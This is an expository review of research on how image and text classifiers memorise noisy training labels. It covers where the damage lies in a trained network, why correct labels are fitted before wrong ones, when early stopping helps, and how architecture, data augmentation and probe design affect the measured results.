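If the damage is confined to the last few layers, restoring one of them might repair the network. Stephenson and colleagues replaced the weights of a single layer in the fully trained VGG-16 with that layer's weights from an earlier epoch. They left all the other weights unchanged and did no further training.

Rewinding the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's accuracy. Rewinding an early layer didn't help, and the further back it was rewound, the worse the network did. The early layers' weights had kept improving, while the later layers' weights had improved and then got worse.

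The three fully connected layers after the rewound layer kept their final weights, and they still classified well once they received better features. So in VGG-16, much of the problem was just before those layers.

On AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. On ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect. For the final layer, accuracy on new images was highest when Stephenson and colleagues returned it to its random starting weights and kept the rest of the network as trained, so the layer's training had reduced accuracy.

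Rewinding shows where the damage is but is less useful as a remedy. It requires weights saved during training and a way to choose the epoch, and anyone who has both could use the early-stopped network instead.

### The neighbours of a mislabelled image

The width of a network also affects where mislabelled images end up. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, studied this with a score based on nearest neighbours. For each mislabelled training image, they found the k correctly labelled training images with the most similar features in the last hidden layer. Their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, u·v / (|u||v|). The score is

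P = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = majority class of the k nearest clean neighbours of image i]

where m is the number of mislabelled images, yᵢ is the true class of image i, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with four mislabelled images and k = 5.

| True class | Given label | Five nearest clean neighbours | Majority | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
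| cat | dog | cat, cat, dog, cat, deer | cat | yes |
| truck | automobile | automobile, truck, automobile, automobile, ship | automobile | no |
| bird | airplane | bird, bird, frog, bird, airplane | bird | yes |
| deer | horse | deer, deer, horse, deer, deer | deer | yes |

Three of the four match, so P = 75%. The truck has moved into the neighbourhood of its wrong label.

Gu and colleagues trained networks of many widths with 10% or 20% label noise and looked for double descent, in which test error falls as networks get wider, rises to a peak around the width at which they can just fit every training label, and then falls again. For a fully connected network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, P stayed around 70% as test error rose towards its peak. In wider networks, P rose to nearly 100% and test accuracy to 85%. For a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, P rose to about 60%, dipped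 near the peak in test error, and returned to about 60% in the widest networks.

They argue that wide networks isolate each mislabelled image among correctly labelled images of its true class. A new image of a cat that resembles a mislabelled cat then has mostly correctly labelled cats around it, so the network is more likely to classify it correctly. The matching curves are some evidence that isolation causes the lower error, but they don't establish it, because widening a network changes many other things too. The digits are also easy to tell apart by similarity alone, so a very wide layer could score highly just by preserving the similarities between the original images.

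The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 contradicted the hypothesis. P rose at first, then fell to zero at the width where the network could fit every label, and stayed at zero in wider networks. A figure caption in the paper reverses this result, but Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, restates it clearly. In wide ResNets, the features of mislabelled images largely match the class of the wrong label. Test error still fell as the ResNets got wider, so the second descent doesn't require isolation. With added noise, however, the wide convolutional networks had about 5 points higher test accuracy than the wide ResNets.

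Newer networks behave like ResNet-18. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took two networks already trained on ImageNet, a small vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and trained them further on noisy labels. They counted the training images whose ten nearest neighbours in the last layer mostly carried a different label. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human labelling errors made 39.4% of the labels wrong, such images made up 45.0% of the training set for the transformer after two epochs. After 40 epochs, when the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, they made up only 9.0%.

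They also checked which class lay nearest to each mislabelled image, excluding its labelled class. Across 19 noisy settings, this was the true class for only 0% to 8% of these images. Random guessing among the other nine CIFAR-10 classes would be right 11% of the time, and every CIFAR-10 result was below that. A cat labelled "dog" had moved away from the cats in particular, as well as joining the dogs. A plausible reason is that, while the network still recognises the cat, the cross-entropy loss pushes down the cat score far more than the deer or ship score.

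The damage was again greatest at the end of the network. Li and colleagues built a detector that uses gradients to find wrong labels, and tried it on different parts of the transformer. When it used only the final features and output probabilities, it ranked a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 95.7% of the time after two epochs, but only 65.4% of the time at the end of training. With gradients from the last four blocks of layers, it still did so 95.8% of the time at the end of training.

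*Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a different outcome for text. In a BERT model trained to classify film reviews with 10% label noise, the last-layer features of mislabelled reviews were often more similar to those of their true class than to those of the other class. The low noise rate can't fully explain this, because the share of images with disagreeing neighbours in Li and colleagues' transformer still fell from 9.0% to 0.9% when only 8.3% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The difference may depend more on how completely each model had fitted its wrong labels.

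The position of a memorised cat labelled as a dog depends on the network. In small or very wide simple networks, it can remain among the cats even in the last hidden layer. In fully fitted ResNets and vision transformers, it usually lies among the dogs in that layer, though it may still lie among the cats in earlier layers. This matches the results of Ketha and Ramaswamy, who could repair the small networks by replacing the final weights but could not repair ResNet-18 that way.

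### Tight training clusters and new images

Late in training, the clusters in the last hidden layer often become extremely tight, which researchers call neural collapse. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) describe its four parts in *Memorization-Dilation*. The features of all training examples with the same label converge to one point, and these class centres become equally far from one another. The final weights for each class line up with its centre, and the network eventually assigns each example to the class with the nearest centre.

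Collapse groups training images by their given labels, so it does not show that a network has learned the true classes. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found collapse even when the labels were completely random. A network trained on such labels would do no better than chance on new images, but a plot of its training images in feature space, coloured by given label, would still show perfect clusters.

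Theory supports distinguishing feature collapse from low test error. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved that when a three-layer network's training loss and its gradient are both small, examples with the same label must have nearly identical features. Their guarantee that test error also vanishes requires the classes to be well separated in the input data, a condition that random labels violate.

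Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. They measured memorisation as the distance between the features of mislabelled training images and the average features of test images from their true class. They also measured dilation, the ratio of the spread within each class of test images to the distance between classes. The square root of dilation increased with memorisation, roughly linearly until memorisation became large.

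Their explanation is that a network has to move similar images far apart to give them different labels, which also makes it place new images less consistently. In most of these experiments the last hidden layer had only two features, so the results are not artefacts of a projection. Repeats with more features showed similar trends.

Very wide networks may escape most of this damage. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared the features that networks learned from clean and noisy labels, also using test images. For each image they found its nearest neighbour in one set of features, A, and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance in the other set, B. Their measure is

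Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

where N is the number of images. A value near 0 means that A predicts the neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that the two are unrelated. With 2,000 images and an average rank of 100, it is 0.1.

For a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this measure fell towards zero in both directions as the networks got wider, meaning that moderate label noise hardly changed which test images were neighbours in the last hidden layer. Neighbours in the class scores computed from that layer still differed between very wide networks trained on the same noisy labels from different random starting weights, and the differences grew with the noise. Most of the damage from label noise in these networks therefore appeared in the step from features to scores.

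Umar and colleagues tested only these two simple designs. The convolutional one has the same layout as the network in which Gu and colleagues found mislabelled images among images of their true class. The result may not carry over to ResNet-18, where the mislabelled images had moved away from their true class.

They also trained fully connected networks on completely random MNIST labels, then fitted a new classifier to the hidden features using the true labels. This classifier did worse on new digits than one fitted to the features of an untrained network with random weights. So when Ketha and Ramaswamy's true-label probes did well on networks trained on random labels, it was probably largely because of separation that existed before training.

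## Why correct labels are fitted before wrong ones

Early in training, a network usually assigns mislabelled images their true classes, and only later does it reproduce the wrong labels. The main reason is that correct labels are consistent across similar images, while random wrong ones aren't. In CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, about 64 of every 100 cat pictures have the label "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 4. Weights that respond to features cats share, such as fur and pointed ears, get a consistent push towards "cat" from the 64 pictures, while the pushes from the other 36 go in nine different directions and largely cancel.

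The derivative of the loss with respect to each class score, pᵢ − tᵢ, gives the size of these pushes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so a cat picture labelled "cat" pushes the cat score up by 0.9, and one with any other label pushes it down by 0.1. The table adds up the pushes from 100 cat pictures, assuming for simplicity that the network gives them all the same cat probability.

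| Cat probability | Upward push from 64 correct labels | Downward push from 36 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.64 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.4 | 32.4 |

At the start, the net push is 54 upwards. With clean labels it would be 90, so the noise weakens the push by 40% but doesn't change its direction. The upward and downward pushes balance at a cat probability of 0.64, and a network that could respond only to features common to all cats would stop there. A real network can lower its loss further by using details specific to each picture to raise the cat score on the 64 labelled cat and the wrong label's score on each of the 36 mislabelled ones.

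### Early experiments

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels, then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell.

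They also measured how complicated the networks' class boundaries were by finding the share of images whose predicted class would change after a tiny change to the pixels. This share rose greatly as the networks moved from fitting the true pattern to fitting random labels. In another test, they trained 100 networks for one epoch each. With true labels, many images were classified correctly by almost every network or by almost none. With random labels, the images differed much less in how many networks classified them correctly, as one would expect if few of them fit a common pattern.

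*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports how fully connected networks classified mislabelled examples during training. By epoch 5, the networks gave 96.3% of these examples their true class at a noise rate of 20%, and 82.8% at a rate of 80%. They gave the wrong label to at most 3%. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy had peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before the networks were reproducing many wrong labels.

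Networks can learn the correct labels even when these only slightly outnumber each wrong label. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each. With α = 100 on MNIST, about 11 of every 101 images of a given digit have the correct label, and about 10 have each wrong label. A convolutional network still classified 91% of test digits correctly. With α = 10 on CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy. With α = 5 on ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet had the true class among its top five predictions for 70% of images.

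Their explanation is that random labels roughly cancel when training averages the gradient over a batch of examples. Larger batches did make a small network more robust. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss:

L = −log p_true − (α/K) Σₖ log pₖ

With this loss, accuracy no longer fell as α increased. The second term favours equal probabilities for all classes, so it weakens the push towards the true class but doesn't favour any particular wrong one.

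Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only about half as much when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, and it didn't drop noticeably when they were pure static. This fits the majority argument, because labels on unfamiliar images have less effect on the features that identify cats or trucks.

Networks need more data when the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The correct label also has to be the most common one within each class. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, networks still performed well when errors were biased towards particular classes, until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

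In most of these experiments the same image appeared many times with different labels, so no network could fit every label. A check on MNIST with distinct images gave essentially the same accuracy. Even so, the results are better evidence about how networks learn the true pattern than about what happens once a network has fitted every wrong label.

### How mislabelled examples come to dominate

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shift in the table also occurs in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The data form two clouds of points, centred on v and −v, and some labels are random. Each example's contribution to the gradient is its input vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the given label.

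At first, the differences between predictions and labels are similar in size for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority moves the classifier towards v, the direction that separates the true classes. As the classifier improves, the differences shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones. The gradient then begins to point in directions perpendicular to v. With enough dimensions, the classifier can use these directions to fit every wrong label.

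*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same shift in neural networks. Early in training, the gradient from correctly labelled examples outweighs and cancels the gradient from mislabelled ones. This effect fades, and the mislabelled examples begin to affect the training steps around the best point for early stopping.

If this account is right, changing the balance of the gradients should prevent memorisation. Liu and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss of each example:

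λ log(1 − Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and s is a running average of the network's own earlier predictions for that example. The penalty rewards agreement with those predictions, which were mostly correct early in training. It keeps correctly labelled examples contributing to the gradient after their ordinary gradients have nearly vanished, and it counteracts the gradients from wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a ResNet-34 reached 89.2% test accuracy with the penalty and 81.9% without it. At 80% noise the figures were 73.9% and 53.8%. In the paper's measurements, the penalty largely cancelled the gradients from mislabelled examples, though it may also help in other ways.

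### A theorem with two stages

A linear classifier can't learn features, but *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a small network that does. Each input consists of two patches. The signal patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed vector and y is the true class, either +1 or −1. The noise patch ξ is a random vector independent of the class. In a photograph, the signal might be a cat and the noise patch the particular sofa behind it. Label noise is separate from the noise patch and flips some of the labels, at rate τ₊ for class +1 and τ₋ for class −1, both below one half.

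The network has m filters for each class. It applies each filter w to both patches, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function), and averages over the filters:

F(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ [ReLU(wᵣ·yμ) + ReLU(wᵣ·ξ)]

The output is f = F₊ − F₋, and its sign is the predicted class. Every training step adds multiples of μ and of the training examples' noise patches to the filters. A filter for class j, which is +1 or −1, therefore always has the form

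w = w₀ + jγμ/|μ|² + Σᵢ ρᵢξᵢ/|ξᵢ|²

where w₀ is its random starting value. The signal coefficient γ measures how much the filter has learned about the true pattern. The noise coefficient ρᵢ measures how much it has memorised about training example i.

In high dimensions the patches are nearly perpendicular, so they hardly interfere with one another. The network's score in favour of the given label, averaged over filters, is then approximately:

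- γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct
- ρᵢ − γ if the label is wrong

If the score is positive, the network outputs the given label.

Many examples contribute to γ, but only example i contributes to ρᵢ. If both flip rates are τ, the update rules imply that γ initially grows faster than ρᵢ by a factor of roughly

(n/2)(1 − 2τ) × |μ|²/(σ²d)

where n is the number of training examples and σ²d is the typical squared length of a noise patch. In the paper's simulation, n is 100, |μ|² is 400, σ²d is 2,000 and τ is 0.1, which gives a factor of 8.

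In stage I, γ therefore grows larger than every ρᵢ. Han and colleagues proved that at the end of this stage the network fits every correctly labelled example and predicts the true class of every mislabelled one.

In stage II, the mislabelled examples begin to outweigh the correctly labelled ones in the gradient. An example with score s contributes to the gradient with weight 1/(1 + eˢ). Suppose γ is 2 and every ρᵢ is 1. A correctly labelled example then has a score of 3 and a weight of 0.047, while a mislabelled one has a score of −1 and a weight of 0.73. If one example in ten is mislabelled, it has more weight than the other nine combined. The mislabelled examples now push γ down, and their noise coefficients continue to grow. Once ρᵢ for a mislabelled example exceeds γ, the network outputs its wrong label.

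The theorem guarantees that this happens for a fixed share of the training set by the time the training loss is close to zero. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flip rates, so if 20% of one class and 10% of the other have flipped labels, the test error is at least 5%.

Memorisation also depends on each wrong label staying the same throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a method that injects fresh random label errors during training. Memorisation grows at first but then oscillates within a fixed range, because errors that keep changing don't push ρᵢ consistently in one direction. Meanwhile, the network continues to learn the signal.

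### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's guaranteed loss of test accuracy depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input contains the true signal and a noise patch taken from the training set, with some fresh noise added. Han and colleagues justify this by noting that real training and test images share irrelevant features, such as backgrounds. In their proof, the errors come from test inputs that reuse the noise patches of memorised mislabelled examples. A completely new noise patch would be nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones, so the network might still classify an input with such a patch correctly. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about the order of learning than about how much memorisation harms accuracy on new images.

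The order depends on the strength of the signal. The proof requires n|μ|²/(σ²d) to stay within constant bounds as the problem grows. Han and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis in which that quantity shrinks towards zero. In that setting, the noise coefficients dominate from the start, and the network never goes through a stage where it assigns mislabelled examples their true class.

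The proof also covers only two classes, although Han and colleagues say it extends to more, and it assumes that label errors don't depend on the input's content. The final layer stays fixed, so all memorisation has to happen in the filters. In the MLPs and small CNNs that Ketha and Ramaswamy repaired, much of the fault lay in the final weights, which the theorem can't explain.

Han and colleagues observed the two stages on real images when they trained a VGG network on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell at first, then rose to 100%. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions highlighted wings and car outlines early in training and scattered background details later, though these maps come from a few selected images and are only illustrative.

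### Why early stopping works

If training ends after stage I, the network has learned the signal and doesn't yet output the wrong labels. Han and colleagues proved that its test error at this point is at most exp(−d/(Cn)), where C is a constant. This error is very small because the theorem requires d to be much larger than n².

At the end of stage I, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 (about 0.69), and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least log 2. This supports the common practice of treating high-loss examples as suspect, though the separation is guaranteed only at that point in training.

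Nobody can calculate the best time to stop training on a real dataset, so practitioners watch accuracy on held-out data. This can work even when the held-out labels are noisy. Under symmetric noise, where each label is replaced with probability p by one drawn uniformly from all K classes, a classifier with true accuracy a agrees with an expected share (1 − p)a + p/K of the held-out labels, which is highest when a is highest. This is not guaranteed under class-dependent or structured noise. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that later layers are more sensitive to wrong labels than earlier ones, so a single stopping point for the whole network is a compromise.

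Han and colleagues' description of the network as "ignoring" the mislabelled examples in stage I is true only of its predictions. A cat labelled "dog" still affects the weights, and its push towards "dog" gets stronger as the network assigns more probability to "cat". By the end of stage I, the noise coefficients for mislabelled examples have grown substantially, but they aren't yet large enough to change the output.

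The early-stopped network therefore correctly classifies the picture as a cat rather than rejecting the example, and it has learned nothing about when to abstain.

### Exceptions to the usual order

Networks don't always fit correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using the whole training set for every step. In the first epochs, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, and with a three-layer network on MNIST. They suggest that when every step uses the whole training set, a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one.

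The arithmetic task also lacks the simple shared features that the majority argument depends on. No two pairs with the same answer have the same first number or the same second number, so correct labels have nothing obvious in common until the network learns the rule. This may explain why correct labels had no early advantage, but it doesn't explain why wrong ones were ahead or why the same thing happened on MNIST.

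The networks still learned the rule. The weights of each hidden unit formed a roughly periodic pattern, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A network can therefore form features that capture the rule without fitting the correct labels first.

Early stopping does not always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 pictures of automobiles with random "cat" or "dog" labels. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorised the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks were most accurate after they had fitted every random label, and longer training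 did little harm. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, so it probably does not depend on automobiles being easy to tell apart from cats and dogs.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, deep image classifiers don't benefit from early stopping even when label noise is extensive. Taken as a general rule, this conflicts with the results of Ortego and colleagues, whose residual network lost much of its accuracy late in training when 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. Randomising a fifth of the labels in a two-class task makes only about a tenth of them wrong, so the difference in noise may explain much of the conflict.

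Their theory gives some support to this reading. It concerns kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to each training input and don't learn features. One part of the similarity measure is linear and captures the shared rule, and the rest allows the method to fit individual exceptions. Let R be the strength of the linear part divided by the strength of the rest, and let ε be the fraction of labels that are random. Early stopping helps only if

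R > 1 / [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]

The threshold falls from about 1.06 when 10% of the labels are random to 0.30 when 40% are, so more noise makes early stopping useful for a wider range of kernels. Below the threshold, test error keeps falling until the method has fitted every label, because the method can fit the exceptions without disturbing the rule. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know whether large networks develop a similar balance, or which aspects of their size, architecture and training would produce it.

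## How architecture, data augmentation and the probe itself shape the result

In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose that a network trained on noisy labels still learns useful features when its architecture suits the true task better than it suits the label errors.

They measure this fit by counting training examples. Suppose the true rule consists of several steps, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the network has a module N₁, N₂ and so on for each step. Then

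alignment = maxⱼ M(fⱼ, Nⱼ)

where M(fⱼ, Nⱼ) is the number of examples that module j needs to learn step j to a chosen accuracy. The hardest step sets the value, and a lower value means a better fit.

Li and colleagues train a network on noisy labels, then test its features by fitting a linear model to them using a small set of correct labels. This test has the same limits as Ketha and Ramaswamy's true-label probes.

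### Networks that suit the task

Li and colleagues ran their most controlled experiments on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Each node had a number, and the true task was to find the largest number in the graph. The wrong labels instead gave the largest number of links at any one node. They compared three designs. DeepSet uses the nodes but not the links, so it can't count links. The max-max network passes information along the links but takes maximums throughout, which suits the true task. The max-sum network adds up information from each node's neighbours before taking a maximum, which is almost exactly the calculation that produces the wrong labels.

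Replacing the read-out with the linear model cut the error about 1,000-fold for DeepSet and 10-fold for max-max, but barely at all for max-sum. The hypothesis predicts this order.

DeepSet's gain is less impressive than it looks. In the supplement to *How does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, an untrained DeepSet with the same kind of linear read-out had an average error of only 0.00005%, compared with 0.00001% after training on correct labels. The untrained error is probably so low because random layers do little more than rescale each node's number, so the maximum over nodes is already close to a multiple of the answer. Training on correct labels helped the other two designs much more, reducing the error from 0.79% to 0.01% for max-max and from 54% to 3% for max-sum.

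Li and colleagues also made CIFAR-Easy, which has the same images as CIFAR-10 but labels that follow an artificial rule. An MLP learns this rule from fewer examples than a CNN needs. One type of noise replaced some of the rule-based labels with the ordinary object classes, which suit a CNN. The table shows percentage accuracy on the artificial rule, first for the network itself and then with a linear read-out fitted to correct labels for 10% of the data.

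| Labels replaced by object classes | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.55 → 100.00 | 96.84 → 99.86 |
| 50% | 90.46 → 100.00 | 68.07 → 95.48 |
| 75% | 60.16 → 99.96 | 26.97 → 56.59 |
| 90% | 31.08 → 99.83 | 13.24 → 17.96 |
| 100% | 10.25 → 99.22 | 10.07 → 10.08 |

In the last row, both networks score at chance, but only the MLP's features still carry information about the correct labels. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the CNN has the advantage instead. With 50% symmetric noise, a new read-out raised the CNN's accuracy from 56.9% to 69.2% but lowered the MLP's from 38.1% to 36.2%.

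In the last row, none of the training labels followed the artificial rule, so training can't have taught it to the MLP. The MLP's features probably carried the necessary information from the start, whereas the CNN seems to have discarded that information while learning to recognise objects. This is good evidence that architecture affects what training destroys, but weak evidence that architecture helps a network form new features from noisy labels.

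A suitable architecture doesn't always protect the features from label noise. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, a ResNet-18 with a new read-out reached 46.7% accuracy at 80% noise and 31.8% at 90%. Training the same architecture from scratch on only the correctly labelled tenth of the data worked better, reaching 59.7%.

The type of noise matters as much as the amount. On CIFAR-100 with 80% class-dependent noise, the ResNet-18's own accuracy was 7.4%, but a new read-out raised it to 64.5%. With 80% symmetric noise, the new read-out reached only 26.9%. If most pictures of one class get the label of one particular other class, the wrong labels still group similar pictures together, so a network can learn good features from those groups even though it gives the groups the wrong names.

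Li and colleagues quantify this with mutual information, which measures how much a given label reveals about the true class. With 100 equally common classes, a correct label provides log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If 40% of labels are wrong and all errors in a class go to one other class, 5.67 bits remain. At 80% the figure rises to 5.92, because the labels have become more predictable again. With 40% symmetric noise, only about 3.0 bits remain. (The paper gives 3.54, but its sum leaves out the terms for wrong labels.)

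They also prove that useful features survive when the true and wrong labels depend on the same features and differ only in the final step. However, the proof trains each module separately on the correct output for its own step, which ordinary training never does. The theorem therefore shows that a well-suited network can learn such features, but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce them.

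### Random labels with augmented images

Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping when they trained networks on random CIFAR-10 labels. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, which changes an image slightly each time it is used in training but keeps its label. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with random crops, flips, colour changes and mixup.

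Their network was a ResNet-18 without its final layer, followed by a read-out with one hidden layer. They probed the features entering the read-out with a vote among the 20 nearest training images and with a linear classifier, both using the true training labels. The table shows each probe's accuracy on new images.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 43.8% |
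| Random labels | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 92.5% |

Training on random labels produced much better features than those of an untrained network when the images were augmented, and worse features when they were not. The network fitted all the random labels in both cases. Since the labels held no information about the true classes, the improvement must have come from the images and the way augmentation altered them.

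Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's capacity, meaning the number of examples it can memorise in a given number of training steps. A ResNet-18 can memorise 50,000 separate images. Training on B versions of each image gives it 50,000 × B examples to fit, which soon becomes too many to memorise individually as B grows. But all versions of an image have the same label, so the network can give them similar features and memorise only 50,000 groups.

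For squared-error loss, simple algebra shows why random labels still encourage this. Take an image with label y and B augmented versions, for which the network's outputs are f₁, …, f_B with average f̄. The average loss splits into two parts:

(1/B) Σₐ |fₐ − y|² = (1/B) Σₐ |fₐ − f̄|² + |f̄ − y|²

The squared loss, averaged over altered versions of a picture, is the variance of the network's outputs plus the squared error of their average. Only the error of the average depends on the label. For example, if the label is 1 and two versions give outputs of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.13, of which 0.04 is variance and 0.09 is the error of the average. Training can remove the variance by making the network insensitive to cropping and colour changes, and it will do this whether the label is right or wrong. Work on learning without labels has found that features unaffected by such changes often separate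 objects well.

Anagnostidis and colleagues divided the average distance between two versions of an image by the average distance between different images. The ratio was 0.87 before training and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. Training on random labels with augmentation lowered it to 0.68, about the same as training on true labels with augmentation.

Two experiments support the capacity argument. In the first, each version of an image had its own random label, and with enough versions the network could no longer fit them all within 980,000 training steps. In the second, all versions of an image kept the same label, and the probe's accuracy rose with the number of versions until it passed its accuracy on the untrained network.

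A third experiment replaced the augmented versions with different photographs. Each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was given 50 stand-ins from the same true class, all with the same random label. The probe reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. Sharing a label among pictures of the same class is therefore not enough to reproduce the effect of augmentation. The 50,000 photographs were few enough to memorise individually, and different cats look much less alike than two crops of one cat.

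These results don't fully separate capacity from the other effects of augmentation. More augmented versions also give the network a wider range of changes to ignore, and stronger augmentation produced better features even when the supply of versions was unlimited. If a network formed equally good features while it still had room to memorise every version separately, that would be evidence against the capacity argument.

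The good features appeared only after about 3,000 epochs in which neither the training loss nor the probe accuracy improved. Both then improved quickly. Anagnostidis and colleagues also fitted probes to the random labels. These probes stayed at chance throughout the ResNet and succeeded only in the read-out, where the true-label probes failed, so almost all the memorisation in this set-up happened in the read-out.

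### How averaging removes label noise

Probes fitted to corrupted labels raise a different question, because the fitting procedure may itself remove much of the noise. The clearest case is the nearest class mean, one of the probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested. Let μ_c be the average features of images that truly belong to class c, and μ̄ the average over all images. If classes are equally common and each label is redrawn at random with probability p, the images labelled c have average features

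m_c = (1 − p)μ_c + pμ̄

The noise pulls every class average towards the same central point without changing its direction from that point. At 80% corruption, the averages are one fifth as far apart as they would be with correct labels. If the true averages are equally far from the centre, a probe that uses the noisy averages gives the same answers as one that uses the true averages.

The noisy averages are estimates from a finite dataset, but CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 images per label, so the random error in each average is about one seventieth of the spread among individual images. A probe that didn't average would do far worse. If it copied the label of the single nearest training image at 80% corruption, it would be right about 28% of the time, even if that image always belonged to the correct class.

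Averaging can't separate classes that the features don't distinguish. If a layer gives cats and dogs the same average features, the averages computed with noisy labels will also be the same. Averaging therefore explains how a probe can find the true classes despite wrong labels, but it doesn't show whether training produced the features that separate them.

Comparing the probe's accuracy before and after training helps to show how much it depends on learned features. In the ResNet-18 that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained at the higher corruption levels, the minimum-angle probe on some early layers was more accurate before training than the network ever became. Much of the gap between probe and network in that ResNet can therefore arise without learned features. In the MLPs and small CNNs, the probe's accuracy rose along with the network's in the first epochs, so training contributed to the probe's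 accuracy.

The number of features in a layer may matter too. In most of the networks tested, the minimum-angle probe did best on the layers with the most features. Random layers with many features can preserve much of the information in an image, which would help to explain the results before training. The CNN on CIFAR-10 was an exception at low corruption, where some smaller layers did better than the largest one.

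Ketha and Ramaswamy used only symmetric noise, so their experiments couldn't test one prediction of the averaging explanation. If 80% of the cat pictures had the label "dog" and 80% of the dog pictures had the label "cat", the average for each label would lie closer to the wrong class. A probe based on averages should then confidently swap the two. If it still found the true classes, something other than averaging would have to be responsible.

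### How much a small read-out can memorise

A linear read-out has too few weights to memorise a large dataset unless the features help it. *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear layer on frozen features has about 0.1 adjustable weights per training example in its experiments, compared with about 220 in the networks that usually memorise wrong labels.

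A linear layer on 512 features couldn't fit arbitrary labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With ten classes, the layer has 5,130 weights and biases, and a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can separate only about 1,000 unrelated points into two arbitrary groups.

Yi and colleagues first trained networks on correct CIFAR-10 labels. They then froze the features, reset the final layer and trained only that layer on noisy labels, with either 80% symmetric or 40% class-dependent noise. The share of wrong labels that the layer reproduced fell during training, whereas it normally rises when the whole network is trained.

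The experiment shows that a small final layer won't memorise much by itself if its features are good. So when a full ResNet-18 fits every wrong label, its earlier layers must be doing some of the memorising. The read-out that Anagnostidis and colleagues used had a hidden layer, which gave it more capacity to memorise. The experiment doesn't show that useful features survive noisy training, because its features came from correct labels.

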